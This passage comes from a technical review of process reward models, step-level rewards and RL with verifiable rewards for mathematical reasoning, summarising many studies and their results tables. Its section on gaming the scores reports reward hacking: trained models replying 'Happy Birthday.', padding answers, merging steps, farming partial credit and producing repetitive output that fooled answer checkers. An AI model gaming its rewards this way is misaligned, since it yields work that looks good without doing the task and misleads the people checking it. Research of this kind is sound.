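Using a stronger model to write the continuations doesn't remove the errors, because strong models often correct an earlier mistake. When *Athena* (2025) tried a reasoning model, over 98 per cent of steps counted as correct, so the labels hardly distinguished good steps from bad. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with the human ones in PRM800K. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps, whichever of seven models wrote the continuations. Agreement in *Math-Shepherd* was 86 per cent, probably in part because the problems were easier.

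### How well PRMs find errors

A PRM can choose right answers without being good at finding wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested error-finding directly, using 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30 per cent.

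Many solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, and their share rose with difficulty:

| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, about half of the solutions that a program checking only the answer would have marked correct contained flawed reasoning. The exact figures depend on the models, which date from 2024, and on which solutions the researchers discarded.

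A judge's score on ProcessBench is the F1, which combines its accuracy on solutions with an error (a) and on solutions without one (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 100, so its F1 is 0. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.9 on school mathematics but only 23.8 on Omni-MATH, and averaged 31.5 overall. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. General-purpose models that were only prompted to find the first error did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

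In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then compared sources of labels. They trained PRMs from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and tested each on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven mathematics tests.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
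|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No PRM (majority vote) | none | 66.2% | not applicable |

The PRM trained on human labels had the smallest dataset and was by far the best at finding errors, but it was slightly worse at choosing answers than the PRM trained on the new continuations. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote.

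Best-of-N tests count only final answers, so a PRM does worse on them if it rejects a right answer with faulty reasoning and better if it misses the fault. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ProcessBench solutions of this type, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2 per cent of cases, averaged over the four problem sets, and the one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data in 3.8 per cent. Several publicly available PRMs behaved much like ORMs, giving their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions.

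Automatic labels also change how a solution should be scored. A PRM trained on continuations estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so each step's score already reflects the steps before it. If that chance stays at 0.8 through five steps, multiplying the step scores gives 0.33, even though the solution still has an 80 per cent chance of ending correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that for these PRMs, the last step's score worked better than the product or the lowest score.

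To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a language model's judgement agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60 per cent of the data. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. When it chose among eight solutions, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time, just ahead of the majority vote. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for an ORM of the same size. This lead is far smaller than the one Lightman and colleagues found, though their PRM chose from many more solutions.

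Xie and colleagues tried to repair the labels instead of discarding the solutions. They used a language model to identify continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. They then used the PRM's own predictions to revise any labels that differed sharply from them. Together, these changes raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4, about the same as that of a PRM trained on PRM800K. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that careful step labels matter for this test. Its new method beat an ordinary PRM trained under the same conditions, but the PRM from Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on far more step labels, had the best overall score.

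### PRMs that write out their checks

The PRMs described so far score each step without explanation. Newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and can learn from far fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels, covering about 8,000 steps, and fine-tuned other reasoning models on them. The resulting PRMs beat ordinary ones trained on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

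The human labels still mattered. The PRM was clearly worse when Khalifa and colleagues selected written checks only by whether the overall verdict matched the final answer, even though it had almost twice as much data. The PRM trained on step labels also beat ordinary PRMs by 8 points on physics and 4.5 on programming, although it had trained only on mathematics. The physics test had 86 questions, so an 8-point lead is about seven questions.

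Khalifa and colleagues also describe weaknesses. The PRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes it harder to rank solutions that all pass. After marking one step wrong, the PRM is more likely to reject the steps that follow. Writing out the checks also takes more computing power.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM without human labels or an answer key. A model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. These labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89 per cent of 788 steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check. The PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. When the researchers gave the checking model the right answer instead of taking a vote, the resulting PRM scored slightly lower, at 66.4. They explain that the checking model then tended to approve bad steps in solutions with the right answer and reject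 good steps in solutions with a wrong one. A PRM trained to give written reasons as well as verdicts scored 65.7, so the reasons did not help in this experiment.

Proofs are harder to label automatically because they have no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote each proof in ordinary English and paired every step with a line of Lean. If a line failed Lean's check, a second model judged whether the mathematics or just the code was wrong. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

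Lean's verdicts are exact, but the labels for the English text are less reliable. Another model audited an early version of the data. It marked only one of 52 proofs labelled correct as wrong, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed four classes of error that mostly reflected problems with the code. In the two largest remaining classes, the auditing model still rated 13 of 30 rejected steps as sound.

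The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on either these labels or PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. The table compares the two trained models with the original Qwen3-4B and with Claude Fable 5.1, which received only a prompt. LeanPRM-Bench and Hard2Verify test how well a model checks proofs and other hard solutions, and IMO-GradingBench uses proofs for problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Each test has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

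| Judge | ProcessBench | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean-checked labels | 74.9 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Even without this training, Qwen3-4B scored much higher on ProcessBench than the older, larger PRM trained on PRM800K, which scored 56.5. Much of the recent progress therefore comes from better starting models that reason before they judge. The labels still matter, but each set helped most on material like its own, with PRM800K better for the short solutions in ProcessBench and the Lean-checked labels better for proofs. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the Lean-checked training data, so the other tests are stronger evidence that this training generalises.

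Learning to solve problems did not make the model better at checking solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B by rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on new problems of the same type rose from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench barely changed and its scores on the other tests fell.

Training PRMs on better-checked labels has so far improved selection only slightly on the hardest problems. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, the PRM trained on Lean-checked labels picked a correct one 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for a random choice. The PRM trained on PRM800K picked a correct one 33.2 per cent of the time, and accepted about 79 per cent of all the proofs, although human graders had marked only 30 per cent as correct.

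## Training a model against step-by-step rewards

Developers can use a process reward model (PRM) to pick out good solutions without changing the language model. They can also use the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, to train the language model to write better steps. In principle, these scores give it more to learn from than a check of the final answer. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, a program that checks only the answer gives it 0, and training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. On a hard problem, every sampled solution may be wrong and earn the same reward. The language model then learns nothing from them under an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem.

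### Credit for each step

The training algorithm has to decide how much credit each step deserves. The usual objective, as Pan and colleagues set it out, adds up the rewards. Since a step affects everything that follows, its credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

credit of step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

Summing PRM scores rewards padding. If sound steps score 0.9 each, a five-step solution totals 4.5, and adding five harmless restatements of the problem raises the total to 9. If wrong steps have negative scores, the model can also gain by stopping before it attempts a step that might be wrong.

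*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a solution from one of its training runs. The solution's first three steps set out a plan, and the other six try to carry it out. The last row of the table shows the credit under the paper's alternative method, which bases it on the weakest step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
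| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit, weakest step | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the sum makes the three planning steps more likely and every later step less likely, even steps 4 and 6, which the PRM approved, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Under the weakest-step rule, every step up to the worst one gets that step's score, and the steps after it get zero. Adding more good steps can't raise the lowest score, so the model gains nothing by padding its answer. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores and then adds up the results as usual.

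When Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to choose among finished solutions, multiplying the step scores gave almost the same results as using only the weakest step's score. The choice of rule matters far more in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 the model averaged around 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 per cent before training. With the weakest-step rule, it reached 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent when the reward came from a program that checked final answers.

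### How models game the scores

The weakest-step rule did not stop the model from ending its answers early. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the model eventually learned to score well without solving problems. In the main run this happened at training step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writing nothing. Such a reply contains no wrong step, so even its weakest step can score well. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows.

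Another version of the training compared each solution with the average score per step. This penalised solutions with many steps, so the model learned to put the whole solution into one long step, which defeated the purpose of checking steps one by one.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also reports severe reward gaming, with models repeating unnecessary steps. It proposes capping high scores and replacing each score with the difference between neighbouring ones. When the algorithm adds up these differences, the scores in the middle cancel, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. The paper also found that an outcome reward model (ORM) added nothing when a program could check the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps.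 In its example, the correct answer is 117, which always earns 1, while a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6. For any other answer, the reward depends on the steps, and repeating steps in a loop reduces it by 0.3.

Cheng and colleagues got their best results, and training stayed stable, when they supplied the right answer for 800 of their 8,000 problems and used the PRM's scores on all 8,000. But a model can also exploit the program that checks answers. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model started to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the program marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

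### The first comparison

The earliest large comparison of the two approaches avoided these problems because it never added up step scores. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter base model and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and trace error (the share of right answers reached with at least one wrong step). In one solution with a trace error, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

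They trained the model by expert iteration, which repeats two operations. First, the model writes many candidate solutions and a selection rule picks the best. Then the researchers fine-tune the model on the selected solutions. They ran five rounds with each of three selection rules:

- Final answer: write 96 solutions and keep those with the right answer (or, when starting from a fine-tuned model, one of them at random).
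- ORM: write 96 solutions and keep the one that the ORM scores highest.
- PRM: write 96 versions of the next step, keep the one that the PRM scores highest, and continue from there.

The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from final answers alone. The process reward model (PRM) started as a copy of the ORM and then learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Some runs began with the base model and five worked examples in the prompt, and others began with a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions (SFT). At test time, each model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

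| Start | Training rule | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Five examples | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT | none | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT | none | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT | none | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT | Final answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
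| SFT | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitating worked solutions (23.5 against 22.3 per cent error), but far more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Training with either reward model removed most of the faulty reasoning, and the ORM did this as well as the PRM. The small differences between them aren't meaningful, since each trace error was measured on 200 solutions. The PRM-trained model's trace error of 3.8 per cent could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 7.1, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see a mistake.

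The ORM did so well because it had learned to judge steps, even though its training labels recorded only whether a solution ended in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched human judgements of steps 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer and comparing. In school mathematics, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so the two kinds of label rarely conflict. On olympiad problems, Zheng and colleagues later found a wrong step in about half of the solutions with right answers, so an ORM may be a much poorer substitute for a model trained on step labels there.

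Most of the improvement in the table came from choosing among 96 solutions, not from training. The SFT model already had a trace error of 3.5 per cent when the PRM chose among its solutions. The effect of training was clearer when each model gave only its most likely solution. Final-answer error then fell from 41.1 per cent after SFT to 35.0 with the final-answer rule, 34.4 with the PRM and 31.2 with the ORM. The step labels therefore gave no advantage in that test, although the PRM had been trained on very few of them. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, the type of feedback made no noticeable difference.

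### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

The strongest practical argument against step rewards is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model without them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding it only for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

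DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company dropped them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Third, a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up with the model complicates the whole process.

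The last objection applies to any learned reward. DeepSeek also limited R1's training against a preference model, which rewarded helpful answers to general requests, to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training risked reward hacking. The happy birthday messages in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worry was justified. But those experiments also gave good results before the model began gaming the reward, and better results when a few checked answers were mixed in, so "inevitably" is too strong for a PRM used alongside a program that checks answers.

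### Rewards for progress

A few months before R1, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had argued that PRMs trained on automatic labels were measuring the wrong thing. Those PRMs estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, and as rewards they had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2 per cent. A high chance may be due to the earlier steps. One step may lower the chance of success by 0.05 and still leave it higher than another step that raises it by 0.20 from a worse position. Setlur and colleagues therefore reward the change:

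progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

A step that only restates the question gets no reward because it doesn't change the chance of a correct answer. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so padding doesn't raise the total either.

The chance depends on which model has to finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues call that model the prover, and show that it should be a different model from the one being trained. Reinforcement learning on final answers already estimates progress for the model being trained, so adding the same quantity again provides no new training signal. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either, because they succeed or fail regardless of where they start, so progress is close to zero for good and bad steps alike.

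The difference can be larger for a prover that gets several attempts. Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. If the prover is the same model with four attempts and a perfect checker, its chance rises from 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, a gain of 0.42 instead of 0.2. With a hundred attempts, both chances are almost 1, so the gain nearly disappears. Setlur and colleagues found that moderate numbers of attempts worked best, and that even a prover weaker than the trained model could help it.

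Setlur and colleagues added these rewards to the outcome reward and tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the model needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to learn as much. This is one of the best results for step rewards, but the rewards don't measure whether a step is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would earn a high reward because it gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though the step is invalid. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

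PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui and colleagues, produces step rewards without step labels. It builds on the formula behind direct preference optimization (DPO), which expresses a reward in terms of two models' log probabilities. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a model trained in this form to recognise right answers also scores every token. Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still depend heavily on checked answers. In their tests, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9 per cent, while two models trained from the same base with outcome rewards alone averaged 48.0 and 48.3. The training recipes differed in other ways too, so a gap of less than a point is weak evidence about the effect of PRIME's rewards.

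### Keeping the final answer in charge

Fluent but wrong solutions are a problem when the reward combines a program's verdict with a PRM's scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the largest value of an expression in four variables. The model assumed that all four were equal and derived 3/4 in neat, consistent steps, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM gave this solution 0.736.

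The PROGRS method subtracts the average PRM score of all the wrong solutions to a problem from each wrong solution's score. In this example the average was 0.643, so the bonus shrank to 0.093. The bonuses for wrong solutions add up to zero, so the PRM can only rank those solutions against one another. The method also lowers the score of solutions in which the PRM's confidence fluctuates from step to step.

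Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in MATH, with eight solutions per problem. Its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems was 74.9 per cent. Training on outcomes alone gave 68.4 per cent with the same number of solutions and 69.7 per cent with twice as many. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8 per cent, below both outcome-only results, so the same process reward model could help or harm depending on how its scores entered the reward.

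The advantage was less clear for a larger model. When the trained model had 7 billion parameters, PROGRS scored higher than the stronger of two outcome-only runs on the MATH problems (81.5 to 77.3) but lower on a set of AMC problems (57.0 to 66.0), and its average over six tests was about half a point lower. This may be because the PRM also had 7 billion parameters, so its feedback was more useful to a smaller model than to one of its own size.

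In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the PRM only to find the first error, which is the task researchers usually test PRMs on. Every part of a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the text before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward. If that average is 0.3, the text before the error ends up with +0.2 and the rest with −0.3, whereas outcome rewards alone would have penalised both equally.

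Wrong solutions often contain useful work. Among 3,000 of them, 88 per cent had at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up about a third of the text on average. Liu and colleagues also had a model continue from these openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, and it solved eight that it had failed in all 32 of its first attempts. They take this as a sign that the model had the necessary knowledge but made a mistake partway through. But it made 32 new attempts from each opening, or up to about a thousand per problem, so some of the successes may be due to the extra attempts.

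The model also learned to exploit this method by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues stopped this by not rewarding the last part of the text before the first error. The model could increase its reward just by moving the label "Step 5", which supports DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define.

With this correction, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average across eight mathematics tests. A simpler method that mixed the average PRM score into the outcome reward did worse than GRPO for all three models.

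### Written judgements as rewards for proofs

A program can't check a proof written in ordinary English, so there is no outcome reward to rely on. Developers can instead ask a language model to read the proof, list its faults and score it. DeepSeek, which had rejected learned rewards for R1's reasoning, used this method in DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Its verifier gives a proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which becomes a reward for the model that wrote the proof.

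A verifier trained only to give the right mark could do so for a bad proof by inventing faults. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and made the verifier's reward also depend on that check. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work and received a higher reward for an accurate assessment, which encouraged it to find and fix errors before finishing. Using a lot of computation at test time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

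Proofs are the best case for rewarding the quality of reasoning, because they consist entirely of reasoning. They are also where an unreliable judge does the most harm. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the PRM trained on PRM800K on olympiad-level proofs, and it accepted far more of them than were correct. If a developer used it as a reward, at least three in five of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a judge and the model it trains can adapt to each other while results on independent tests stagnate or decline. One way to detect this is to have people grade a sample of the proofs.

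### How much step rewards add

The table gives a rough measure of what step rewards contribute when a program can check the answer. It shows average scores on mathematics tests before training, after training on outcomes alone, and after the same kind of training with the best use of step rewards. The tests differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Starting model | Before | Outcomes only | With step rewards |
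|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| *Reasoning State Propagation* | One model | 59.2 | 63.0 | 65.4 |

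Step rewards account for between 7 and 42 per cent of the total gain in these rows, and outcome rewards for the rest. These shares probably overstate the contribution of step rewards, because each study was presenting its own new method. Some of the averages also depend on one small test. A single set of AMC problems accounts for 4.5 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 5-point gain, and without that set the gain would be 0.6 points. The other two models in that study still gained more than 3 points without those problems.

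The result in the last row has the same weakness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trained a PRM to estimate the chance that each step breaks a sound solution and the chance that it repairs a faulty one. The researchers used its scores only when every sampled solution to a problem was wrong. The whole advantage over outcome rewards came from AIME problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3 to 38.9 per cent, while the differences on the other five tests roughly cancelled out. In the same experiment, training with an ordinary PRM built from human step labels left the model at 59.0, slightly worse than before.

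However, step rewards can save training time. Cheng and colleagues' model matched the accuracy of outcome rewards in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Running the PRM takes extra computing power. Liu and colleagues report that it takes up about a tenth of the time for each training step, while Rezaei Ravari and colleagues warn that it can substantially increase the computation needed for training.

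Some of this gain depends on human feedback. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of people's judgements of individual steps. The PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* learned from a fifth of PRM800K and from labels marking whole solutions as right or wrong. The language model trained against this PRM averaged 65.4, compared with 61.6 when the PRM learned without the human labels. Liu and colleagues and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues instead used versions of Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which learned from step labels produced by language models.

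The newer studies also don't show whether step rewards make reasoning more valid, which was the original argument for them, because they report how often the trained model gets the right answer but not how often it does so through sound steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came from faulty steps, using problems that current models find easy. They found that a reward model trained on final answers did just as well as one trained on steps.

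## Training on checkable answers: new reasoning or better aim

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the simplest case for studying what a reward does to a language model. A program checks the answers, so RLVR needs no learned reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Raters' tastes therefore can't affect the result, and there is no learned score to exploit, unlike with step rewards. Some researchers also apply RLVR directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so any change must come from the reinforcement learning.

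Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) clearly raises the share of problems a model gets right at the first attempt, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to solve problems that the base model couldn't, or it may have become more likely to produce solutions that the base model already found occasionally.

### Counting several attempts

To tell these explanations apart, researchers let both models try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

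1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems. Nobody knows p exactly, and using the measured success rate in its place gives a result that is too low on average. Researchers therefore sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c right ones, and use an unbiased estimator:

pass@k for one problem = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If one of four answers is right, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using the success rate of 0.25 would give 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. When k equals n, a single right answer makes the estimate 1, so the pass@k curve at the largest values of k can depend on a few lucky samples.

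Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it solves 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The curves cross near k = 18. The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer. The base model is better only for someone who can sample many answers and check them, since 95 per cent of its answers are wrong. But the base model's lead at k = 64 shows that training made the model lose solutions it used to find.

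### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this on real tests. They compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only right answers. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and wrote up to 1,024 answers to each problem.

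The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt in all six mathematics tests, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has 272 university-level mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Programming gave similar results, although the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

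A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved, those it got right in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one validly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the researchers removed problems that the base model could guess without any working, then found valid solutions to five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The samples are small, but lucky guesses evidently don't explain most of the base model's successes after many attempts.

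Coverage fell further as training continued. The table shows one of Yue and colleagues' own runs, tested on 821 competition problems they kept out of the training data.

| Training steps | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, with a loss of about seven problems out of 821. Most of the loss came later. The results also depended somewhat on the algorithm. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared on this test matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, so their statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at high k is too strong. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128.

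They also tested a model trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model beat the base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR stays within what the base model could already do. However, DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning from a much larger base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether R1's useful ways of reasoning came from that base model or from its reinforcement learning.

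### Why solutions disappear

In theory, RLVR should raise pass@k for every k, because at the idealised optimum correct answers become more likely on every problem that the base model can solve at all.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to how few answers the model generates per problem during training, typically eight. If each answer has a 0.05 chance of being right, all eight are wrong 66.3 per cent of the time (0.95⁸), and GRPO gets no signal from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights, and the model may stop producing the rare right solution before training has reinforced it.

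Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to time spent training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts on average, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can improve first-attempt accuracy but can barely improve pass@256, and it may damage the model's ability to solve other problems.

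They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64 per cent of its training, up from 16 per cent. The table gives the average score on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Passes through the training set | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
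|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes therefore lowered coverage by 4.6 points and raised the first-attempt score by 0.4 points. Stopping early would have avoided much of that loss, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' figures.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where in a solution the narrowing occurs. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones the model never found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles.

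| Training steps | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

After 275 steps, the trained model still solved more puzzles within 256 attempts than the base model. This is weak evidence of new reasoning, because fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's answers were in the required format. The fall after step 50 is more informative, because the trained model had mostly learned the format by then.

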